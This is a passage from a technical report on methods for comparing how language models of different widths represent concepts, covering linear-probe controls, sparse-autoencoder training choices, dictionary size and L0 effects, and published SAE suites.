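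accuracy ≈ Φ( (Δ/2) · √(1 − d/N) / √(1 + 4d/(NΔ²)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z. For the difference of means, if the clouds are equally wide in all directions, the factor √(1 − d/N) drops out. Here are the values for 3,000 examples and Δ = 2, where unlimited data would give 84% at both widths:

| | d = 1,152 | d = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 2(d + 1) | 2,306 | 4,098 |
| Chance that random labels are separable | almost 0 | almost 1 |
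| Training accuracy on random labels, least squares | 79% | 93% |
| Held-out accuracy on the concept, least squares | 75% | 67% |
| Held-out accuracy on the concept, difference of means | 80% | 78% |

Although the concept is equally readable in both models, the wider one looks better on training accuracy and the narrower one looks better on held-out accuracy.

Real activations fit these assumptions only loosely. They often vary mainly along a few directions, so a probe may need very large weights along the others to fit random labels, and even a mild penalty on large weights prevents this fit. The table shows roughly how large the effect can get without precautions.

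### Four controls

Both accuracy formulas depend on width and sample size only through the ratio d/N, so the first control is to use the same number of examples per coordinate. With ten per coordinate, the two models need 11,520 and 20,480 examples, and least squares reaches about 82% in both. If the activations vary along a similar number of directions in both models, using the same total number of examples for both is fairer. The tester can run the comparison both ways and trust a difference that appears both times.

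The second control is to tune the penalty separately for each model. As the penalty grows, the direction of a least-squares probe approaches the difference of means. In the example, tuning would therefore shrink the gap between the widths from about eight percentage points to two or less.

The third check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty and layer. Training accuracy then shows how much the probe can memorise. Held-out accuracy should be at chance. A higher value suggests that data leaked between the training and test sets, or that the tester picked the best of many layers after seeing the test results.

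The last control is an untrained model of the same shape, because a probe can predict a label even from the activations of a model with random weights. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) found that probes on the hidden layers of small networks were perfectly accurate before training. *Calibrated concept profiles* found a weaker effect in the residual stream of a language model, where median accuracy before training was 0.653. The untrained model needs the same shape because a wider random layer gives a probe more combinations of the input to choose from.

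*The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) reports that probes for positive and negative emotion were more accurate in models more than 2,000 dimensions wide than in narrower ones. The models came from different families and differed in size, so width is only one possible cause. Subtracting the score of an untrained model of each shape would show how much of the difference comes from training.

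### How recent studies use them

Liang and colleagues applied several of these controls to eight models that read technical drawings written out as text. One set of probes classified the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent, into eight types. Another classified whether a whole drawing had too few constraints, too many or the right number. They compared each model with an untrained copy at the same layer. The scores below are for relations in the Qwen2.5 family, where chance is 0.125, and the widths come from the models' published configurations:

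| Parameters | Width | Trained | Untrained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 896 | 0.678 | 0.489 | 0.188 |
| 1.5 billion | 1,536 | 0.691 | 0.483 | 0.208 |
| 3 billion | 2,048 | 0.694 | 0.475 | 0.220 |
| 7 billion | 3,584 | 0.709 | 0.516 | 0.193 |

The trained models' score rises at every step, but its gain over the untrained copies peaks at 3 billion parameters. Using the untrained copies as a control therefore removes the steady trend. But with only one untrained copy per model, differences of 0.03 in the gain may be due to chance.

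The control made an even bigger difference for whole drawings. Trained models scored 0.718 to 0.739, only slightly above the 0.676 to 0.690 of untrained copies. Decision trees on the raw numbers in the drawings, with no language model, reached about 0.70.

The control with permuted labels was less informative. Liang and colleagues report selectivity, the score on the true labels minus the score on permuted ones, of 0.558 to 0.597 for relations. Together with the trained scores, this implies a permuted score of about 0.12, which is chance level. Subtracting it corrects for guessing but provides little information about memorisation.

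Li and Subramani used a more demanding version, in which each distinct word form had the same random label wherever it appeared, so a probe that had memorised words would also do well on the test set. In early layers, linear probes identified a word's dictionary form with 80–100% accuracy, but selectivity was close to zero. For grammatical form, accuracy was mostly above 90% and selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6. For concepts that belong to whole passages, a tester could assign random labels to topics or templates in the same way.

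They also trained a small nonlinear network with 64 hidden units on the same vectors. It was slightly more accurate than the linear probe on dictionary forms but less selective, so at least part of its extra accuracy probably came from memorisation. Garg and colleagues showed that a concept can survive in a form that linear probes can't detect, so a nonlinear probe is still worth running on the narrowest model, where it might find such a concept. Its extra accuracy over the linear probe counts only if it exceeds what the same network gains on control labels.

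### A probe that needs 107 of 5,376 coordinates

*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) reports what looks like strong concentration. The model is a version of Gemma 3 27B, with a residual stream 5,376 wide, that carries information from each layer to the next token and can make up to four passes per token. Extra passes correct some answers and spoil others. Aviss trained a small probe to predict, from the residual stream at the first generated token, whether another pass would spoil the answer. On GPQA-Diamond (198 difficult science questions), using the probe to decide when to stop raised the number of correct answers from 101 to 117.

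Aviss then looked for the coordinates that the probe needed, first ranking all 5,376 by the size of their weights in the trained probe. The top 761 reproduced the probe's results exactly. Starting with the least important of these, Aviss set each one to zero and left it there if the results stayed the same. This left 107 nonzero coordinates, or 2% of the stream.

This search is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders an earlier decision. It found 107 inputs that are enough for one trained probe to give the same results on these questions, but 107 may not be the minimum. A different order of removal could leave a different set, and a retrained probe might need fewer. The count also depends on how the fixed weights balance each other. Keeping the top 1,500 coordinates, which include all 761, cut the number of correct answers to 99. Adding coordinates can't remove information about the concept,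 so the drop must come from the probe's weights.

There is also too little data to rule out memorisation. The probe was trained on 357 vectors from 121 questions, all in the benchmark used to test it, and only 48 of those questions had an answer that another pass would spoil. Aviss argues from Cover's theorem that the probe's output layer, with ten inputs, can fit arbitrary labels on at most 11 points. But that bound leaves out the first layer, which holds 53,770 of the probe's 53,781 parameters. Even a linear probe on 5,376 coordinates can fit any labelling of 357 points in general position. On 107 coordinates, the theorem's threshold is 216 points, which is fewer than the 357 vectors but more than the 121 questions. The number of questions may be the more relevant count, because vectors from the same question are probably similar.

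Better evidence comes from leaving out one of the 48 questions at a time, retraining the probe on the rest and testing it on the one left out. The probe on all 5,376 coordinates got 29 of 48 right. It flagged 37% of vectors, so guessing at that rate would get about 18 right. This is reasonable evidence that the stream contains some signal about spoiled answers, though Aviss chose the layer partly because it passed this test.

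A linear probe on the 107 coordinates got 39 of 48, but all 48 questions had already influenced the choice of coordinates, so none of them was really left out. Choosing coordinates with the test questions can produce high accuracy even from pure noise. Suppose that each of 121 questions, 48 of them of one kind, has 5,376 random coordinates, and someone keeps the 107 that correlate best with the labels. Leaving out one question at a time on those coordinates would then give an accuracy of about 99%. The search in the paper was less direct, so its bias may be much smaller, but the 39 is not reliable evidence that the small set is better than the whole stream.

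The linear probe also seems to have flagged more vectors. If Aviss used the same significance test for both, the reported p-value of 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ implies that the linear probe flagged about 53% of the vectors. Random flagging at that rate would give about 25 of 48, so some of the improvement from 29 to 39 probably comes from flagging more often.

A sound version would repeat the whole search each time a question is left out, and compare the result with that from 107 randomly chosen coordinates. It would also rotate the recorded vectors and search again. Rotation would change the count in most models, but the coordinates may be less arbitrary in this one, because it mixes in the previous token's information with a separate learned strength for each coordinate. Even if the count passed all three checks, it would describe only one model.

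## Measuring a concept with sparse autoencoders

An SAE is a natural tool for counting how many directions a concept uses, because it can give house cats and lions separate latents where a linear probe merges them. But the count depends on the SAE as well as the model, and models of different widths can't share an SAE, because a dictionary of directions with 1,152 coordinates can't be applied to a residual stream with 2,048.

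### Training the autoencoder

In matrix form, the encoder and decoder of an SAE with m latents are

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

Each latent has one row of W_enc, one column of W_dec (its direction) and one entry of c. The traditional loss, with its penalty on total activity, is

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

A larger λ lowers L0, but finding the λ that gives a particular L0 takes trial and error. The penalty also shrinks the activations of latents that stay active. If one latent with activation f reconstructs a concept of strength 1, the loss (1 − f)² + λf is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, which is only 0.8 when λ = 0.4.

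In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems with a TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the squared error, and L0 equals k. This suits a comparison of widths because the tester can set L0 directly. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out the drawback that every token gets the same number of latents, however much there is to represent. A variant called BatchTopK sets only the average number per token across a batch, so the number can vary from token to token.

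Both models' residual streams need the same normalization, and the one recommended for probes works here too. Gao and colleagues instead subtracted the mean of each vector's coordinates and scaled every vector to length 1. Subtracting the mean, as LayerNorm also does, treats one direction of the stream differently from the rest.

Some latents die during training, meaning they stop activating, so the nominal dictionary size can be misleading. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were still in use. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no precautions. In an SAE with 16 million latents, only 7% died when they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct part of the remaining error. A comparison should report the number of live latents alongside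 the nominal size.

Larger dictionaries also need more training tokens. On GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as m^0.6, where m is the dictionary size, so a dictionary 1.8 times as large needs about 1.4 times as many tokens. Training every SAE on the same number of tokens would leave the larger ones further from convergence.

### From latents to a count

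The next step is to find the latents that track the concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues did this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) for a simple family of concepts, the first letter of a word, mostly in Gemma 2 2B. They trained a probe on all latents with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Then, for each k from 1 to 15, they kept the k latents with the largest weights and trained a new probe on those alone.

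Such a curve can be turned into a count by taking the smallest k that recovers 90% of the ordinary probe's advantage over guessing. Suppose the ordinary probe is 95% accurate on a balanced concept, where guessing is 50% accurate. Its advantage is 45 points, so the latents have to reach 90.5%. If the best one, two and three latents reach 80%, 88% and 91%, the count is three. As with probes, the tester should choose the latents on one set of texts and measure accuracy on another.

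Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues instead counted an additional latent only if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected. This rule captures a few large pieces of a concept but misses many small ones. A concept spread over thirty latents that each add 0.02 would get a count of one, so the 90% rule is safer for measuring concentration.

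### How the autoencoder changes the count

An SAE can turn one concept into several latents, or several concepts into one, without any change in the model.

The first of these effects is splitting. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents and an L0 between 35 and 44. The smallest SAE had one latent that responded to weekdays in general, while the SAE with 49,152 latents had separate latents for individual days. A larger SAE can therefore raise the count for "mentions a day of the week" from one to seven without any change in the residual stream.

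Larger dictionaries also capture new information, in addition to splitting existing latents. Bussmann and Leask compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and found that 657 latents in the larger SAE had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding these to the smaller SAE one at a time nearly always reduced its error, so they carried new information. About two thirds of the other 879 increased the error when added, because the smaller SAE already covered what they represent.

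Absorption happens when one concept implies another. Suppose every text about cats adds (1, 0, 0) to the stream and a text about lions also adds (0, 1, 0), giving (1, 1, 0). As with the "happy cat" latent earlier, a single "lion" latent along (1, 1, 0) can rebuild this with less total activity than separate "cat" and "lion" latents, so training for sparsity favours it. The "cat" latent then responds to all cats except lions.

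Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found such a case in Gemma 2 2B. A latent that activated on most words starting with S did not activate on "short", where a latent specific to that word activated instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But its activation was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of the concept to the stream. When they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

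Absorption raises the number of latents needed to detect a general concept, even if the model has a single direction for it. If the "cat" latent doesn't fire on three species that each make up 10% of the cat texts, it detects 70% of the texts, and detecting all of them takes four latents: the "cat" latent and one for each species.

Hedging has the opposite effect, because a dictionary that is too small can hide a second direction and make the model look more concentrated than it is. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues gave a toy SAE one latent for two concepts. In terms of the cat example, a quarter of all texts mention cats, and a fifth of those are about lions. If b is zero, the single direction with the lowest squared error is about (1, 0.24, 0), so the "cat" latent contains some "lion". The toy SAE learned nearly the same mixture.

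One test of hedging in real SAEs added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old latents' directions had moved along the new ones. Random directions served as the baseline. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but some remained even at 65,536 latents. Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows and hedging gets worse as it shrinks, so no dictionary size avoids both.

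Concepts with a curved shape can inflate the count further. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points on a circle, which takes up only two dimensions. The SAEs could keep lowering their loss by using more latents, up to dozens, each covering a shorter arc of the circle. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped helping. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is closer to real language models.

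### Equal dictionaries or equal expansion factors

These effects make the dictionary size the most important choice in the comparison. With 16,384 latents on both streams, the expansion factor is 14.2 at a width of 1,152 and 8 at 2,048. For a factor of 8 at both widths, the narrower model would need a dictionary of 9,216 latents.

What should be equal is roughly the number of latents available per concept, since a generous supply leads to splitting and absorption and a short one to hedging. But that depends on how many concepts each layer holds, which theory doesn't settle. Suppose the wider layer holds 100,000 concepts and has 16,384 latents, or 16 for every 100 concepts. The narrower layer's supply is then:

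| Concepts in the narrower layer | Latents per 100 concepts, equal dictionaries | Latents per 100 concepts, equal factors |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (same as the wider layer) | 16 | 9 |
| 56,000 (proportional to width) | 29 | 16 |
| 32,000 (proportional to width squared) | 52 | 29 |

Using dictionaries of equal size is neutral if both layers hold the same concepts, and using equal expansion factors is neutral if the number of concepts is proportional to width. Neither choice is neutral if the layers divide a fixed stock of concepts between them, as Katta assumed.

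Unless the narrower layer holds more concepts than the wider one, dictionaries of equal size give it at least as many latents per concept. More latents usually mean a higher count, so any bias probably works against the claim that narrow models are more concentrated. Equal expansion factors can bias the result towards the claim, because in the first row they give the narrower model too few latents. Evidence for the claim is therefore more convincing if it comes from dictionaries of equal size.

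It takes only one extra size to run both comparisons. The ratio of the two widths is 16 to 9, so the dictionary sizes should be spaced by that ratio:

| Dictionary size | Factor at d = 1,152 | Factor at d = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 9,216 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| 16,384 | 14.2 | 8.0 |
| 29,127 | 25.3 | 14.2 |

Each row compares dictionaries of equal size, and the diagonals compare equal expansion factors. If the narrower model has the lower count in every row and along both diagonals, dictionary size is unlikely to be the reason. If the order flips between comparisons, the count reflects the SAEs more than the models.

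*ELROND* (2026), a study of an image generator, shows how much the number of latents used for a concept can change with dictionary size alone. Its SAEs for the single concept "monster" all had 32 active latents per input. As the dictionary grew from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, the number active on at least one input rose from 1,497 to 9,228.

### The number of active latents

L0 poses the same problem. An L0 of 64 is 5.6% of the width of a 1,152-wide stream and 3.1% of the width of a 2,048-wide one. Matching the wider model's 3.1% would mean an L0 of 36 in the narrower model. Equal L0 seems the better starting point, because both models process the same text and probably have similar numbers of concepts active on each token.

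Equal L0 does not give equal reconstruction quality, though. With k fixed at 32, Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error. Those models differed in more than width, but a wider stream probably contributes to this. One could instead adjust each SAE until the errors match, but many settings give the same error. According to the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to SAEs on GPT-4, an SAE with 16,384 latents and k = 64 leaves about 47% of the variance unexplained. Doubling either the number of latents or k would lower this to about 43%, but the two resulting SAEs could split concepts quite differently.

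Gao and colleagues also found that their scaling trends stop holding when L0 gets close to the width. With nearly as many active latents as coordinates, reconstruction becomes trivial, and many latents fire on a large share of tokens. On GPT-2 Small, which is 768 wide, SAEs with 512 active latents were worse at matching labelled concepts, and removing a single latent had a less focused effect on the model's predictions. An L0 of 512 would be 80% of the width of the 640-wide DepthBench model but 42% of the width of the 1,216-wide one. As L0 rises, the narrower model reaches this range first, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of width on concepts.

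Even far below that limit, L0 affects how well one latent can represent a concept. Gao and colleagues found the best single latent for each of 61 labelled tasks, and its score improved and then worsened as k increased. In the first-letter experiments, latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to miss many cases but were usually right when they fired, and a high L0 had the opposite effect. The best balance came at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B's layers and 50–100 in the second half. L0 values of 25, 50 and 100 would cover this range and stay below a sixth of the smaller model's width of 640.

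### Unequal dictionaries in practice

The earlier comparison of Pythia, a transformer, with Mamba, where the SAEs had expansion factors of 64 and 16, shows what can go wrong. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj and colleagues asked whether Mamba, which compresses all earlier text into a fixed-size memory, forms different concepts from a transformer. For each Mamba latent, they looked for the Pythia latent that fired on the most similar set of tokens.

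Nagaraj and colleagues describe one Mamba latent as a "junk drawer". It responded to timestamps in tables, slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and capital letters in Spanish text. Its closest match in Pythia responded only to the timestamps. They suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces unrelated patterns together, but note that this is a single pair of latents.

Mamba's smaller dictionary could also explain the grouping. Its SAE had fewer than half as many latents as Pythia's, which left less room for a separate latent for each pattern. Nagaraj and colleagues argue that the grouping is too structured to depend on dictionary size. Training an SAE on Mamba with as many latents as Pythia's would test this directly. If the latent split into separate latents for timestamps and web addresses, the mixture came from the SAE.

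Following a software library's defaults can produce mismatched settings. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), the SAE for Qwen3 4B has 26,624 latents, while the one for Qwen3 0.6B has 32 times the model's width. Based on the models' published widths of 2,560 and 1,024, the larger model has the smaller dictionary, at about 10 times the model's width. Both SAEs have 192 active latents, which is 8% of the larger model's width and 19% of the smaller one's. The paper is about steering and does not depend on comparing counts, but anyone reusing these SAEs to compare the models would have both mismatches in their comparison.

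### Counting only latents that affect the output

Many latents fire without making much difference to what the model does, so one might hope that counting only the influential ones gives a more stable number. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka, who also wrote the distillation paper, tried this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They estimated each latent's influence by multiplying its activity by the gradient of a measure of change in the output. They then set a threshold that 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary exceeded, and applied the same threshold to the larger ones:

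| Dictionary size | Latents above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 |
| 32,768 | 240 |
| 65,536 | 171 |
| 131,072 | 532 |
| 262,144 | 488 |
| 524,288 | 763 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 |

Over this 64-fold range, the number of latents that fired at least once grew by a factor of 15.6, from 15,973 to 249,566, while the number of causally active ones grew by a factor of 4.35. The causal count therefore depends less on dictionary size, but it is far from constant, and it fell by half between the first and third sizes. Sarkar and Deka suspect that this drop came from latents splitting, since two halves of an influential latent can each fall below the threshold.

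Both growth figures depend on cut-offs. A latent counted as firing if it was active on more than one token in 10,000. With an L0 of 100, the average latent in a dictionary of a million fires on about one token in 10,500, so a slightly different cut-off could change the count a lot. For the causal count, lowering the threshold to 0.3 times its original value raised the growth from 4.35 to 12.3, and lowering it to 0.1 times raised the growth to 21.4. Sarkar and Deka had specified in advance that growth should stay below 10 for at least four of five thresholds. It stayed below 10 for only three, and they report the test as failed. An appendix gives growth of 4.0 to 4.7 for thresholds down to a quarter of the original, which is hard to reconcile with the 12.3 at 0.3 times.

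L0 affected the count even more than the threshold did. The SAEs in the table had similar L0 at every size. In another set, where L0 rose with dictionary size, the count reached 28,801, about twenty times as high.

Sarkar and Deka also compared Gemma 2 2B, which is 2,304 wide, with Gemma 2 9B, which is 3,584 wide. They set the threshold separately for each model so that 2% of its 16,384 latents would exceed it, and so counted 328 causal latents in both. They acknowledge that any two models would give the same count under this method, so the match isn't evidence that width makes no difference. They base their claim instead on the similar shape of the two distributions of influence. That similarity concerns all latents together and doesn't show how many of them any one concept uses.

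A single absolute threshold for both models wouldn't work either. The influence needed to rank in the top 2% fell twentyfold between layer 1 and layer 23 of the same model, so models of different depths would get different counts for that reason alone. It is better to measure how much each latent affects an output that depends on the concept, and count the latents that account for half the total effect. This avoids an absolute threshold, but the tester still has to repeat the measurement with different dictionary sizes.

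A causal count also doesn't measure how many directions the model uses. Sarkar and Deka built a toy model with 50 known causal directions and trained 24 SAEs on it, and none of the SAEs recovered any of the 50.

### Controls

A poor reconstruction may have lost the concept altogether. The usual measure of reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average vector. As the title of *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) indicates, a few extremely large activations can distort this measure. If one direction holds 90% of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it perfectly but misses half of the remaining content, the unexplained fraction is only 5%. The paper therefore reports a separate error for the remaining content alongside the total. The separate error matters when comparing widths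 because models differ greatly in the size of their largest activations.

The tester can also put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse its predictions get. When Gao and colleagues did this with their largest SAE, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a common scale that compares the damage with that from deleting the stream entirely, which makes the loss look negligible. For a particular concept, the tester can also run the ordinary probe on x̂ instead of x. If the probe's accuracy falls in one model but not the other, the latent counts are not comparable.

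The next control is agreement between seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. Only 42% of latents were shared for Pythia-160M (32,768 latents per SAE) and 30% for Llama 3 8B (131,000 per SAE). These SAEs were trained on the output of a feed-forward layer, not the residual stream, but residual-stream SAEs did not consistently agree more.

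The overlap fell as the dictionary or k grew, so two models with different settings can have different amounts of noise in their counts. The overlap may also depend on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less consistent than those with an activity penalty, but *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports consistency scores of 0.90 for TopK and 0.79 for the penalty type in one setting for a vision model. That study is also a good template because it covers three expansion factors, three levels of L0 and several seeds.

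Training SAEs with several seeds can't replace training the language model with several seeds. Suppose a count varies with a standard deviation of 2 between language models of the same shape and 3 between SAEs on the same model. Averaging over nine SAEs on one model gives a standard error of 2.2, while averaging over three SAEs on each of three models gives 1.5.

Latents that reappear in dictionaries of different sizes are a safer basis for a count. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that about 70% of the directions in an SAE with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger one, up to 131,000. The models in that paper produce embeddings for whole texts, so the share may differ in a language model's residual stream. Repeating the count with only the persistent latents would show whether it depends on latents that appear only at some dictionary sizes.

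The SAE also needs testing on an untrained model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the two sets of SAEs had similar reconstruction error and similar interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when it fires. Such scores therefore can't show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

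Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated trained models from randomized ones, the spread of each latent's activity over different tokens. In trained models, this spread increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomized models, it was usually lower and did not grow in the same way, because their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. If the untrained copy of a narrow model needs as few latents for a concept as the trained one, the low count probably comes from the words in the text.

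The last control uses data with a known answer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses artificial streams with 100 coordinates and 3,200 random directions, about 20 of them active at a time. The SAE has 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the true values. A tester could generate such streams at widths of 1,152 and 2,048, giving each concept one direction at both widths, and run the full procedure on them. Any difference in the counts would then come from the procedure, and a difference between real models would have to be larger than that to be meaningful.

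### Which public SAEs allow a fair comparison

Training so many SAEs is expensive for large models, so most researchers start from published ones. The main suites hold different things equal:

| Suite | Models | Widths | Dictionary sizes | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 640 to 5,376 | 16,000 and 262,000 at every layer, more at four depths | Ranges from 10–20 to 90–150 |
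| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | 2,048 to 5,120 | 16 times the width (also 64 times for mixture-of-experts models) | 50 and 100 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32,000 and 128,000 | Not relevant to a comparison of widths |

Gemma Scope 2 is best for comparing models using dictionaries of equal size. At four depths (25%, 50%, 65% and 85%), its intermediate dictionary sizes also allow one exact match of expansion factors. A dictionary of 16,384 latents on the 640-wide model and one of 65,536 on the 2,560-wide model both have a factor of 25.6. All its SAEs use a form of Matryoshka training, in which inner groups made up of the first few latents are also trained to reconstruct the stream without the rest. This reduces absorption but, according to *Feature Hedging*, increases hedging, because the inner groups act like very small dictionaries.

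*Qwen-Scope* (2026) allows comparisons at equal expansion factors and equal L0. It also includes two models of the same width, Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3.5 2B (both 2,048 wide), whose SAEs have the same dictionary size and L0. Width can't explain any difference between their counts, so if that difference is as large as the one between a narrow and a wide model, the narrow-wide difference is weak evidence for an effect of width. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained all 256 SAEs in *Llama Scope* on one model, so their suite can be used to measure the effect of dictionary size but not of model width.

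When models are compared using SAEs from different suites, differences between the models are hard to separate from differences in how the SAEs were trained. The suites use different training text, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the text behind Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope as proprietary. Qwen-Scope also leaves out unusually large activations during training, without giving the exact cut-off. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used ready-made SAEs to study whether models' written reasoning matches their internal concepts. They found that the shared latents mattered across most layers in Qwen3 but only in a few layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Since each family's SAEs came from a different suite, part of this difference may come from the SAEs.

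None of these suites includes dense models with matched parameter counts, so they can't be used to test the claim about width. The dense models in Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope have more parameters as they get wider. Qwen-Scope's two mixture-of-experts models are only 2,048 wide despite having 30 and 35 billion parameters, but their design differs too much from that of the dense models for a fair comparison. Using the DepthBench models would require training new SAEs, which takes little compute at that scale. Training an SAE with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of the 1,216-wide model with 500 million tokens takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 40 minutes on an A100 at 40% of its peak speed. A test could use nine language models across five widths, with three seeds each for the narrowest and widest and one for each of the others. Training SAEs on each model with every combination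 of three dictionary sizes, three L0 values and three SAE seeds would require 243 SAEs per layer, or about a week on one GPU.

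## What to do when probes and autoencoders disagree

Probes and difference vectors may show a different effect of width than SAEs do. One reason is that a probe learns from labels and may use any direction that separates them, whereas an SAE learns without labels to reconstruct the whole stream with few latents active at a time. A concept therefore gets its own latent only if that makes the reconstruction more accurate or more sparse.

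### One direction, nine latents

Suppose a positive review adds a vector c of length 1 to the stream in both the narrower and the wider model. Each review is about one of nine subjects, such as films, books or restaurants, and each subject adds its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to c and to the other subjects' vectors. Half the reviews are positive, and all subjects are equally common. The narrower model's SAE learns one latent along c. The wider model's SAE splits the concept, as in the "happy cat" example, into nine latents that each fire only on positive reviews of one subject.

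| | Narrower model | Wider model |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that the model uses | 1 | 1 |
| Participation ratio of the difference vectors | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the best single latent | 100% | 56% |
| Latents needed for 90% of the probe's advantage | 1 | 9 |

By the latent count, the narrower model looks nine times as concentrated, although the two models store sentiment in exactly the same way.

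But the same nine latents could come from a model that has nine separate sentiment directions, one for each subject. A linear probe would still be 100% accurate, because it can add the nine directions together. To tell the two cases apart, the tester can train a probe on film reviews only and test it on the other eight subjects. It will score 100% if the subjects share a direction and 50% if they don't. The latents' cosines also distinguish the cases. With one shared direction, each latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the probe trained on all nine subjects and 0.5 with every other latent. With nine separate directions, these cosines are 0.33 and 0.

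Checking that the latents add up to the probe is not enough to tell the two cases apart, because the sum of all nine has a cosine of 0.95 with the probe in the first case and 1 in the second. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* found this kind of pattern for answerability. Probes trained with different seeds had very similar directions. Individual latents resembled the probes only slightly and one another even less, but combinations of latents came closer to the probes. These results fit either case. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) offers better evidence of splitting, because some latents that ranked low for a concept still pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe.

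### How the two methods compare on real concepts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes and SAEs on detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 from other sources to test generalisation. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts, 1.0 on held-out prompts of the same kind and 0.999 on the new kinds. The training score is weak evidence, because by Cover's theorem a linear probe on a stream 3,584 wide can usually fit even random labels when there are fewer than 7,170 examples. The other two scores are strong evidence that some direction tracks the concept.

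No single latent could fit even the training prompts. Probes on about 20 latents fitted them and did almost as well on held-out prompts of the same kind, but they were clearly worse on the new kinds of prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe.

Taken at face value, the probe uses one direction where the SAEs use about 20 latents. Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations and suspect a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts. In that case, the probe's direction is a sum of many concepts, and a high latent count is closer to the truth. Alternatively, the SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. Only the first explanation is about the language model, so a tester who found 20 latents at one width and 10 at another would still have to find out which explanation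 applied.

Part of the gap came from information that the SAEs had lost. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the residual stream, the score fell by 0.002 on held-out prompts of the same kind but by 0.048 on new kinds. Checking the reconstruction only on familiar kinds of prompts could therefore miss most of the loss.

The SAE can also preserve a concept but spread it over several latents, which makes it hard to find in any one of them. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026), a study of a protein-structure model, measured both this spreading and the information the SAE loses. For helices and strands, two common shapes in a protein chain, ordinary probes had F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.82, while the best single latents reached 0.73 and 0.51. A probe on all latents together reached about 97% of the ordinary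 probe's score in one part of the model and about 82% in another. Nearly all of the shortfall in the first part therefore comes from spreading the concept over several latents, while in the second part the SAE has lost more of the concept.

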